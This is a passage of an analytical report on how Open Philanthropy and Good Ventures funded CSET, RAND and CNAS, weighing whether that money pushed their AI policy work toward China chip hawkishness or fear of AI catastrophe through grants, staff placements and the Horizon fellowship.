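| RAND, October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, graduate school, China research centre, research fund | RAND's chief executive | Open Philanthropy |
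| RAND, 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | RAND's chief executive | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund | RAND's chief executive | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, after July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | RAND's chief executive | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | RAND's chief executive | Good Ventures |
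| CNAS, 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security | CNAS, for Scharre's projects | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS, September 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group on military AI | CNAS, for this project | Good Ventures |
| CNAS, July 2022 | $5.15 million over three years | AI policy and governance | CNAS, within the topic | Good Ventures |
| CNAS, after July 2022 | $8.32 million over three years | AI policy and governance | CNAS, within the topic | Good Ventures |

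The RAND rows total $46 million, including $14 million for biosecurity. This is a minimum because it excludes a September 2025 grant of unconfirmed size for testing AI systems. The testing is part of Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. Canary also has money from other donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $38 million raised through a collaborative fund, including about $17 million for METR.

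### Who decides how to spend it

The published grant terms mostly do not require the work that either charge predicts, whether on AI catastrophe or on chips and China. CSET's two 2021 grants are for general support, so the centre can spend them on any of its work, and the two big CNAS grants specify only a topic.

RAND's terms are looser still. The foundation describes its payments there as gifts, and each grant page leaves the spending to Jason Matheny, the president and chief executive. Open Philanthropy had earlier backed Matheny to found CSET, and its staff explained the RAND money partly by saying that they were "impressed with Matheny's past work" in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House. The tax filings, which cover 2020 to 2024, are consistent with the foundation funding RAND because of Matheny, since the Good Ventures money appears only from 2023, after he had replaced Michael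 Rich as president. Interest in AI also surged around then, after the release of ChatGPT, so his arrival may not be the whole explanation.

A foundation that chooses recipients whose judgement it trusts has little need to set conditions, so a lack of conditions doesn't show a lack of influence. If Matheny already shared the foundation's priorities, it could let him choose how to spend the money and still get much of what it wanted. If he had changed his mind about AI after a gift arrived, the terms would have let him spend the money on something else, although the foundation could have declined to make another gift.

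Press accounts have sometimes made the grant terms sound narrower than they are. Politico described the April 2023 gift as money to research existential risk from AI, but the stated purpose was fellowships and research on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy files the gift, along with nearly all the others, under "Potential risks from advanced AI." That heading is good evidence of why the foundation paid, but it doesn't show what RAND's researchers had to study.

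Matheny allocated part of the October 2023 gift to a new centre for China studies, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* shows that he did the same with part of the May 2025 gift. Open Philanthropy filed both gifts under risks from advanced AI. A critic who suspects that safety money pays for hawkish work can fairly point to these gifts, which total $13 million. But neither page divides the money among its four uses, so the centre's share could be anything from a token amount to most of it. The centre's work also need not be hawkish, since a scholar of China may conclude that American officials exaggerate the threat. The second gift adds a little to the critic's case, because by then the foundation knew how Matheny had used the first.

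Unlike the China centre, the CNAS working group on military AI is evidence against a push toward hawkishness, because it brought Chinese and Russian experts into a discussion of how to avoid war. It cost about a hundredth of the October 2023 gift to RAND. But a working group costs much less to run than a research centre, so the difference is weak evidence of which the foundation valued more.

### How much each think tank depends on the foundation

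If money shapes conclusions, the effect should be strongest at the think tank that gets the largest share of its income from the foundation.

For CSET the share is overwhelming. The largest other gift with a published sum is the $2 million that the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page records for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in November 2019. If those were the only two donors, Open Philanthropy's share would be

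101.92 ÷ (101.92 + 2) = 98%.

CSET has other donors, so the funder's true share is lower. Even if the other donors had given $10 million in total, five times Hewlett's grant, the share would still be 91%, so Politico's phrase "funded almost entirely" is fair.

The foundation's grants are a small share of RAND's revenue. Spread over two years, the $39.3 million in the tax filings comes to $19.7 million a year. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, puts RAND's revenue at $356.2 million in the 2022 fiscal year, mostly from the federal government. That makes the foundation's share about 5.5%, or 4.9% using the $399.1 million on RAND's 2021 tax return. Both revenue figures predate the gifts, so these shares are approximate, but RAND's revenue would have had to fall by nearly half for the share to exceed 10%.

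The funding is more concentrated than that average suggests. Good Ventures supplied 79% of the $50 million that Grantable found in grants to RAND from other nonprofits between 2020 and 2024. It is by far the largest of the grantmakers that might fund research no agency has requested. The fairest measure for RAND would be the foundation's share of the budget of the division that works on AI. If that division spent $100 million a year, $19.7 million would be about a fifth of its budget, and if it spent $40 million, about half. These budgets are hypothetical, and some of the money went to biosecurity and the graduate school. But the director of one RAND centre may depend on the foundation far more than RAND as a whole does.

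CNAS falls somewhere between, but there is no reliable figure for its total income. Its latest large grant works out at $2.8 million a year, up from $1.7 million a year under the 2022 grant. The foundation would be supplying half of CNAS's income only if that income were about $5.5 million a year, and a think tank that covers defence, energy, Asia and the Middle East as well as technology very likely brings in more. CNAS's technology researchers probably depend more on the foundation than the organisation as a whole does.

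The money's effect should therefore be clearest at CSET, less clear at CNAS, and visible at RAND mainly in the parts that the gifts support. Readers can test this against the think tanks' publications, but if CSET's papers resemble the foundation's views, that could be because researchers fear losing a grant or because Matheny already agreed with the foundation and hired like-minded people.

Dependence also varies with how often a recipient has to ask for money. CSET had five years of funding from the start, so an analyst who annoyed the foundation in 2020 put no immediate funding at risk. Someone running a RAND programme funded by a series of gifts a few months apart would have reason to wonder more often what the foundation thought of the last paper.

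Coefficient Giving now runs funds that other donors can join, and it advertises them to people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer estimated in March 2026 that this could come to $37.8 billion. If some of that money reaches think tanks through Coefficient Giving, their lists of donors will look more varied, but the same few staff members will still choose the recipients.

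### What the foundation's staff wanted

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, investigated CSET's first grant and recommended several of the RAND gifts, including the two that paid for the China centre. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published in April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift, lists measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk from AI. He wrote that the opinions were his own, not the foundation's, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that further analysis might show some of them to be harmful. He also sat on Anthropic's board at the time, but held no shares and took no pay.

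Three of the twelve ideas concern chips or the data centres that hold them. One would require security features on the most advanced chips. These could let an inspector check that an owner is obeying export rules, limit how many chips work together, or shut them down remotely in an emergency. Another would have the government track advanced chips and require a licence to gather large numbers of them in one place. Muehlhauser argued that without these controls, a developer could get around the other rules by using computing power nobody knew about. The third would require ways to shut down large clusters of chips quickly, such as a power switch not connected to any network.

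A fourth idea, export controls on software, would restrict exports of the most capable AI models rather than chips, perhaps defining those models by how much computing power was used to train them. The remaining eight include licences for developers, independent safety tests, protection against theft, incident reports and legal liability for harm.

Muehlhauser deliberately left chip export controls off the list, as he explained in a footnote. He saw "both pros and cons" in the controls Washington had already imposed. He thought they might be a necessary complement to his other ideas, because keeping chipmaking machines in friendly hands preserves a single supply chain to which governments could later apply safety rules. He also thought technically skilled officials would have to keep updating the controls. He took the October 2022 controls as a model for reaching global regulation of AI,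 with the United States moving first and then persuading other countries to join.

So he saw a use for the controls because he feared an AI catastrophe, which is the link that the charge of hawkishness needs. But he did not argue for beating China. His post never mentions the country, and the software controls he proposed would apply to buyers anywhere. He also doubted policies that a hawk would normally welcome. He had once weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and public money for AI research, but by 2023 he leaned towards thinking that they did more harm than good, because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner.

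The post more directly supports the charge that the money pushed think tanks toward fear of AI catastrophe. The person in charge of the foundation's AI policy grants publicly said that he took the risk of human extinction seriously, and he wanted the government to license and test advanced AI because of it. He ended the post by inviting readers who could offer skills, contacts or money for "developing or advocating" any of its ideas to fill in a form that he and some colleagues would read. This is hard to reconcile with the account in ChinaTalk that the foundation wanted trustworthy information from CSET, not advocacy. However, the invitation was addressed to the public and was not a condition of any think tank's grant.

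Muehlhauser recalled writing around 2021, when CSET received its two later grants, that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. If he meant it, the foundation can hardly have been paying CSET to deliver a settled policy on chips, although it could still have been paying people who would arrive at one. His 2023 list came six months after the chip controls, so it doesn't show whether anyone at the foundation had wanted them beforehand.

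The foundation's later interest in testing AI is closer to what the doom charge describes. Open Philanthropy complained that existing tests could not properly measure abilities relevant to catastrophe, and asked for tests that could "rule in" serious risks as well as rule them out. Ruling in a risk means showing that a stronger system really could, say, help someone build a biological weapon, rather than only that a weak system is harmless. RAND's *Canary* describes the testing project as a way to anticipate both misuse and the risks of autonomous systems before companies release them. The RAND testing grant is thus much better evidence of interest in loss of control than the biosecurity gift is. It could also produce findings that weaken the case for pessimism, since a good test may show that a feared ability is absent.

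Coefficient Giving's aims had broadened by its most recent call for proposals on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy, the call sought projects on policy, oversight and coordination around transformative AI. Groups seeking tighter chip controls and groups seeking talks with Beijing could both have applied.

### What the think tanks promise

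The three think tanks have all defended their independence, but they promise different things. CSET told Politico that it keeps "complete and independent discretion" over which projects it carries out and what it recommends. Hiday, RAND's spokesman, said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the foundation's gifts had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. Unlike CSET's promise, RAND's doesn't cover the choice of research questions, which clients and grantmakers can shape. CNAS said that it takes money from a wide range of sources if the purpose fits its mission. It takes no institutional positions, so its statement is of little help in judging the views of a researcher whose project the foundation funds.

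CSET, the most dependent organisation, thus makes the strongest promise. Its general-support terms back this up on paper, since they give the foundation no formal power to choose CSET's projects. RAND's weaker promise matters less for these gifts than for its ordinary work, because Matheny, not the foundation, formally chose how to use them. One could test Levine's claim that many grantees don't share the foundation's worries by comparing their views with those of the people it turned down, but the grant pages list only those it funded.

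Grant records also leave out most of what happens before an award. CSET's staff reviewed the page about their launch grant before Open Philanthropy published it, which probably made it more accurate but also means that both sides were happy with what it said. If Matheny discussed his plans for RAND with Muehlhauser before a gift, or if the foundation hinted that it would like a China centre, the grant page would still describe the money as his to spend. Nor would the records show that an analyst had dropped a project because the foundation might dislike it.

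A grant page also can't show what would have happened without the grant. CSET would hardly have existed, but RAND is harder to judge. Matheny might have found other money for a China centre, or spent RAND's own. The foundation's gift would then have freed funds for something else, so the project named on the page may not be the one the gift made possible.

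## Staff moves, fellowships and network maps

The grants paid for staff, several of whom had jobs in the White House two years after CSET opened. The best known, Jason Matheny, ran CSET from 2019, held a series of senior posts under President Biden between March 2021 and June 2022, and then took charge of RAND. In September 2023 he also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a new five-member oversight body at Anthropic. RAND told Politico, for its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that it had reviewed the seat for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company.

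Three of Matheny's CSET colleagues also joined the Biden White House. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021. Saif Khan, who studied the chip industry, joined the council's staff that year. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, directed CSET's cybersecurity and AI project until Matheny recruited him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which drew on records obtained under freedom-of-information law.

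This was extraordinary access for a two-year-old think tank, but the reason for it is less clear. New administrations recruit staff from think tanks that share their politics, and in 2021 few people knew both AI and national security. CSET had the money to hire many of them.

### Who pays and who gives the orders

Buchanan entered government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and other outside organisations. The specialists work under the agency's direction but remain employed by the outside organisation, which sometimes does not pay their salary.

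1. Matheny, already in the White House, chose Buchanan to help write the administration's AI policy.
2. Buchanan remained an employee of Georgetown, which continued to pay his salary and benefits.
3. At the end of each month the federal government reimbursed the university.
4. During the assignment Buchanan took instructions from the White House.

So taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay while he was there. Open Philanthropy had paid for nearly all of the centre he came from, but that is different from paying that salary. The Act does not oblige the government to reimburse anyone, though, so an outside organisation can pay the whole salary. In that case, a donor is paying for someone who works on public policy.

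The Washington Examiner raised a possible conflict of interest. Moskovitz, CSET's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first fundraising round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls, and in 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration urging it to keep them. The letter came more than two years after the first controls, so it shows that the company liked the policy but not whether anyone made it for the company's sake. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET do not mean that the centre or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

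### Cruz's letters and Buchanan's reply

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the Act gave private interests a back door into government. His letter to the National Science Foundation (Cruz 2024) began with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had given agencies more than a hundred tasks. The White House reported in April 2024 that agencies had completed every task due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people into AI jobs. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the remaining work.

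Cruz feared that staff lent to the government by outside organisations were shaping policy to benefit those organisations' funders. He named Eric Schmidt, whose money had reportedly supported associates in the White House science office, and Moskovitz, who he said was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), he also wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments and the Federal Trade Commission, and asked all four agencies for names and documents by 15 July.

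Parts of the letter's argument are weak. Cruz acknowledged that agencies could have given the extra work to existing staff. He relied on a New York Post article for Moskovitz's role, and a philanthropist with a stake in one AI company is not the same as "large AI technology companies". Cruz also wrote that the Act gives agencies talent "at no cost", which was untrue of Buchanan. The claim also seems inconsistent with Cruz's own remark that the National Science Foundation had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 such positions. That many positions at a single agency shows how common the practice is.

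His complaint about record-keeping is much stronger. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, so nobody can say how many borrowed officials came from groups with effective altruist donors. Even that number would mean little without knowing how many came from everywhere else, which is also unknown.

In September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order and to identify every RAND employee who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) records that he also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should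 have registered as a foreign agent. These letters document Cruz's suspicions but contain no finding that anyone broke a rule.

Buchanan responded to the general accusation in 2026, telling the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump has used it to hire AI experts too. This is a good answer to the question of who gave him orders, but it does not settle the worry behind Cruz's letters, that an official can serve the president loyally and still bring along the assumptions of the place that trained him. That is equally true, however, of an official from a defence contractor, a law firm or a Senate office.

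### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places many more people, in more junior posts. It grew out of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The foundation spent $2.87 million in 2022 on the first group of fifteen fellows. Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own legal entity. Fellows bound for Congress trained full-time for three weeks, and the others trained part-time for several weeks. Each fellow then had to find a willing host, with introductions and interview coaching from the organisers, and all fifteen did. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending on the host's preference.

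Open Philanthropy (2022) lists ten of those fifteen as going to think tanks and similar nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. One joined CSET, and none went to RAND or CNAS. Two went to the Brookings Institution and two to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, neither of which critics usually count as part of the network. This complicates comparisons between the funded think tanks and the rest of Washington, because the same foundation was paying for researchers at some of the others.

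How the organisers chose the fellows is disputed. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico in 2023 that the programme does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine said that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, even while the founders were its consultants. Both statements look rather narrow beside the early recruitment notices. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum as a way to enlarge the community working between US policy and the foundation's "longtermism-motivated work". The first of the three criteria it listed besides seniority was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities".

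Applicants also had to explain, in 200 words or fewer, how their plans fitted the foundation's goals. A forum member asked how the scheme differed from older ones. The organisers, posting as Technology Policy Fellowship, replied that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity.

The wording then softened. In its notice for the second group, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for alignment with its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". The August 2022 document, from the same summer, welcomed candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. When Politico looked in October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained that language. In its forum notice for the 2026 fellows, the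 Horizon Institute for Public Service (2025) mentions subject knowledge but sets no alignment criterion.

Zwetsloot's denial may well be accurate for Horizon in 2023. Sharing a funder's priorities is also a looser test than believing that AI could end humanity, and a pandemic specialist could have passed it without any opinion about AI. Still, the organisers openly selected the first two groups partly for their outlook, which is stronger evidence than the August 2022 document alone.

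The programme has since grown. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate* job advertisement, with a deadline in February 2026, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and 35 more in training, the largest group so far. Recruitment has widened too. In *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the careers office at Binghamton University, a state university, advertised the 2027 places to its students, few of whom are likely to read an effective altruist forum.

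Horizon's money has also become harder to follow. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share still came from the original funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Horizon received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about four times the cost of the first group, and millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy donors. It also notes that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and that Matheny once sat on its advisory board.

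### What the fellows did

The Washington Examiner counts nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. The published descriptions of their work are short, but a few bear on the two charges. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes her as "supporting export controls". Another fellow, a data scientist at the Commerce bureau that runs the controls, studied whether they could reduce risks from combining AI and biology, so his project involved both chip controls and catastrophic risk. Both fellows received offers to stay in government.

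Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. Other offices told Politico more about their fellows. Senator Todd Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that its fellow, whom it had since hired, worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays for chip factories and research. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesman said that senior staff supervised the fellow and the senator made the decisions. An office would say this whether or not it was true, because no senator wants to appear led by a temporary employee.

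Two ethics specialists objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows did. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows come from. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through an arm's-length foundation.

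Stretton's rule would close most fellowship schemes, since organisations seldom pay for expertise on subjects they don't care about. Skaggs's rule is easier to meet. Open Philanthropy had already published the name and host of every fellow in the first group, although a legislator reading a fellow's memo might never have looked this up.

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows the fellows and measures what they changed. One could compare offices that took a Horizon fellow with similar offices that took a technologist from another program. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, for example, lists fifteen technologists who started in Congress in 2026, with export controls among the subjects they will cover. If only the offices with Horizon fellows began to focus on catastrophic risk, the fellows would be a plausible cause.

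The fellows' own choices would complicate the comparison. Open Philanthropy noted when it designed the scheme that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020. If Horizon's fellows have a similar number, someone who worries about engineered viruses can pick an office that already worries about them. This could happen even if, as Zwetsloot says, Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices.

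### What the network maps count

Several writers have tried to map all the donors, organisations and people involved. David Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of AI risk groups, which has hundreds of entries. Roytburg describes them as ranging from university laboratories to blogs that use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few effective altruist donors and concludes that the ecosystem is "top down". Shared donors can at least be checked, but a map may show a grant for one professor's project and a grant that funds an entire organisation as the same single line. Two groups can also use the same phrases because they read the same books.

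The conservative newsletter DataRepublican announced a map of the effective altruism network in September 2026, soon after the Anthropic researcher's resignation. Its announcement defines effective altruists by how they reason, for instance as people who give future lives the same weight as present ones and would accept a shift in power towards China if slowing AI made extinction less likely. Tax filings and lists of past employers don't show how anyone reasons, so a map built from them has to use some other sign of membership. The mismatch matters in this dispute because Buchanan, who is two steps from Moskovitz by way of CSET, says he has worked his entire career to ensure that the United States and not China leads in AI.

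The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, counted the widest range of connections in its 2026 investigation of the campaign to slow AI development. They include accounts on the effective altruists' forum, a conference talk from ten years ago, former jobs, shared donors, a donation to the same political committee, a marriage, former housemates and past romances. The Review also found that the Wall Street Journal's interview with the researcher who resigned was published 18 minutes before he announced the resignation himself, and took this as a sign of a "premeditated media run" by the network. But sources often agree on a publication time with a journalist in advance, so the timing shows that he planned his announcement and is little evidence of who else did. The investigation does not cover CSET, RAND or CNAS.

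Generous counting makes a network look denser than it is. If a map joins every two organisations that have shared a person, then someone with *k* affiliations creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links. Matheny has five that bear on this story: CSET, the White House, RAND, Horizon's advisory board and Anthropic's trust. He alone would therefore produce

5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10

links, which a reader could easily take for ten separate connections. The sizes of the organisations on a map can be rough too. The person who wrote *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* tried to map the whole AI safety field in spring 2026, and determined or estimated each group's headcount and spending almost entirely from public information.

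A map also needs a comparison group. Suppose Washington has 50 specialists in AI and security, and 40 of them have at some time received a salary or grant from Open Philanthropy or shared a close colleague with it. If these ties don't predict anyone's position, about 80% of a policy's supporters will have one, and so will about 80% of its opponents. A map of the supporters alone would still look damning. None of these maps, as their makers or reporters describe them, includes the ties of opponents.

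Network maps also don't show when connections formed. Open Philanthropy, RAND and Matheny would be linked in the same way whether the foundation's money brought Matheny to RAND or Matheny brought the money. The dates in RAND's tax filings make it more likely that Matheny brought the money.

### Selection or persuasion

If the foundation selected these people, their earlier writing should match their later views.

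In 2007, twelve years before CSET opened, Matheny published an article in *Risk Analysis* arguing that even a small cut in the chance of human extinction could be worth a great deal because of all the future lives at stake. Open Philanthropy did not yet exist, so its grants cannot have given him that idea. But the article used asteroids as its worked example and was not about China. His best-known calls for keeping China behind in chips came after Open Philanthropy funded CSET. Those calls may reflect his years in the intelligence agencies, a view that chip controls are themselves a safety measure, or the influence of colleagues the grant let him hire.

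Matheny's record on China is thin, but Chhabra's fits the selection explanation. He was already writing at Brookings about the contest between China and the democracies when CSET opened, so his concern about China can't be credited to a funder of AI safety.

In his first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Buchanan argued that states break into one another's networks partly for defensive reasons, and that the victims, unable to tell defence from attack, may respond in ways that leave both sides less safe. This is closer to the worries about misperception that led the foundation to fund CNAS's working group than to a case for denying China anything. The book shows that he was thinking about rivalry and technology before the grant, but not that he would have favoured chip controls, so CSET could have influenced him there, as could the White House or events in China.

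Khan is the hardest of the four to classify. His best-known papers on chips came out while he was at CSET, so they don't show what he thought before he had effective-altruist funding. As an analyst hired to study chips, he might have reached the same conclusions at any think tank, or he might have picked them up from colleagues at CSET.

Selection explains the fellows better than it explains the officials, at least at the start, because the first notices named a shared outlook as a criterion. But those notices did not mention rivalry with China, apart from preferring that some think tank applicants have skills in languages such as Chinese and Russian. A fellow who ended up working on export controls therefore probably did so because of the host office or an argument the fellow already accepted. Selection was also loose. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows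 disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays attacking the apocalyptic arguments that their programme's first funder takes seriously.

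## What the funded think tanks published

Between 2019 and 2022, CSET's analysts repeatedly urged Washington and its allies to stop China from making its own advanced chips, citing weapons and surveillance rather than runaway AI. RAND analysts who wrote after the release of ChatGPT worried much more about catastrophe and did not call for measures against China. Neither accusation fits this pattern very well. The pattern comes from a small sample of sixteen publications that leans towards work on China, so it is better evidence of what these analysts argued than of how often they argued it.

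### Text analyses of similar writing

No one appears to have systematically analysed the text of CSET, RAND and CNAS publications on AI. That would require at least two people to independently classify all of those publications or a random sample of them. Researchers have analysed some related texts, though.

In January 2025 President Trump told the White House science office to write an AI Action Plan, and the office asked the public for advice. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, covers the 10,068 replies. IFP's staff used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 replies that came from organisations, and sorted them into 20 topics. Think tanks focused more on security and export controls than other organisations did. Across all the organisations, 194 recommendations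 (about 4%) concerned export controls, most of them asking for stronger or more effective ones, and 605 (about 13%) concerned gathering evidence of AI's risks.

IFP did not separate the funded think tanks from the others, so its figures can't show whether the foundation's grantees stood out. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, compared some of the best-known replies, including those from CSET, CNAS and several AI companies, and found worry about China's progress in nearly all of them. So by 2025 a think tank did not need a particular donor to write about China and chips.

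*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) is a more detailed study of how 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific groups and the press turn AI into a matter of security. This usually means presenting AI as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. In the government texts, the threat was mostly to the nation's survival, while scientists' statements more often spoke of humanity as a whole. These framings correspond roughly to the hawk charge and the doom charge.

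Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages with thirty codes and counted them. In the 2019 report of the national commission on AI, of which Matheny was a member, military themes made up 10.67% of the codes and regulation 3.34%. The report refers to China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. But the military share was highest, at 43.7%, in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which is publicly funded and works for Congress. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate strongly influences how it writes about AI. The research service is a good example, because analysts who work on national security will write about adversaries regardless of who funds them.

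Two other studies are further from the subject. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three manifestos, written by an organisation that fears human extinction, the technology investor Marc Andreessen and a research institute critical of the industry. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* applies statistical topic modelling to the national AI policies of 33 countries.

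### How the sample works

The sixteen publications came from searches for work by CSET, RAND and CNAS on AI, China, chips and catastrophe. Such searches favour papers with "China" or "chips" in the title, so they probably overstate how much of the output is hawkish. Each publication had to date from 2019 to 2026, concern AI or its hardware, and have a subject or aim clear enough to classify. The count leaves out the articles in which CNAS analysts opposed selling AI chips to China in 2025 and 2026, because those belong to a separate dispute.

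The coding asks two questions about each publication, going by its title, summary and recommendations.

1. Does it urge measures meant to hold back China's technology or secure American dominance over it?
2. Does it treat AI catastrophe, meaning mass-casualty harm from misuse or loss of control, as a main danger? The danger has to appear in the central argument or under a main heading. One line in a long list is not enough.

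A publication can therefore fit the hawk charge, the doom charge, both or neither. No second coder checked the answers, and several were close.

### CSET's papers on chips

In December 2019, CSET's first year, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019) identified photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon, as a step in chipmaking that China could not easily manage alone. China needed foreign equipment to make chips with features of 45 nanometres and below. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, and related research took place in the United States. According to CSET's summary of the paper, the three countries could preserve their lead by restricting exports together and make China depend on imported chips for its most demanding AI work, at least in the near to medium term.

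Four months later Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, extended the argument to chipmaking equipment in general. Carrick Flynn had helped run the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. If worry about AI catastrophe shaped CSET's chip work, he is one of the more likely people to have brought it in.

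1. The Chinese government is spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories and may eventually match the best in the world.
2. Those factories cannot operate without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.
3. If all three refuse to sell it, China will find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future.
4. China will then have to go on buying its best chips from firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.
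5. Those countries can refuse to supply particular buyers, or particular uses, that they consider dangerous.

Khan and Flynn wanted to deny China chipmaking machines, but they expected it to keep importing chips, and they wanted democracies to decide which Chinese customers got them. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* makes the same distinction. It recommends barring exports of advanced equipment to China, but only targeted controls on chips, to stop the Chinese government and others from using them against international security and human rights. It is optimistic about the cost, predicting that equipment makers would lose Chinese sales and subsidies at first, but that their revenue should recover as the United States and its allies built new factories of their own.

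This is still a plan to hold China back, and CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* states that aim openly, recommending that the United States and its allies "should undercut China's efforts" to build an advanced chip industry. In May 2022, Andre Barbe and Will Hunt warned in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* that Washington would lose leverage over China if equipment makers moved production abroad. Their paper is a closer call than the others because they also worried that the United States would come to depend on other countries. All five papers count as a yes on the first question.

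None of the papers clearly argues from fear of AI catastrophe. Khan and Flynn cite advanced weapons and technologies for surveillance and oppression as their reasons. The closest thing to an argument about AI safety is the hope, expressed in CSET's paper on supply chains, that democracies controlling chip production could ensure that technologies like AI "are developed and deployed safely and ethically". "Safely" could refer to preventing AI from escaping human control, but it could equally refer to preventing faults in medical devices.

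The papers support the hawk charge's claim about policy but not its claim about motive. Davis said that fear of powerful AI made effective altruists hawkish, so one would expect that fear to appear in the case for controls, but it doesn't. Khan and Flynn may have been making an ordinary security argument, or they may have feared a catastrophe and left that fear out because they were writing for officials who would find weapons more persuasive. The published text doesn't show which. Private drafts might, and so might their views on other policies, because someone secretly worried about runaway AI should also want limits on American developers.

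Davis's 2023 article names four more CSET contributions: a February 2020 brief by Flynn on export controls, and testimony by Matheny to the House that September, Khan to the Senate in March 2021 and Kevin Wolf to Congress in early 2023. All favoured controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. The count excludes them because Davis chose them to support his argument. Including them would raise the share of CSET publications that urge holding China back from six out of eight to ten out of twelve.

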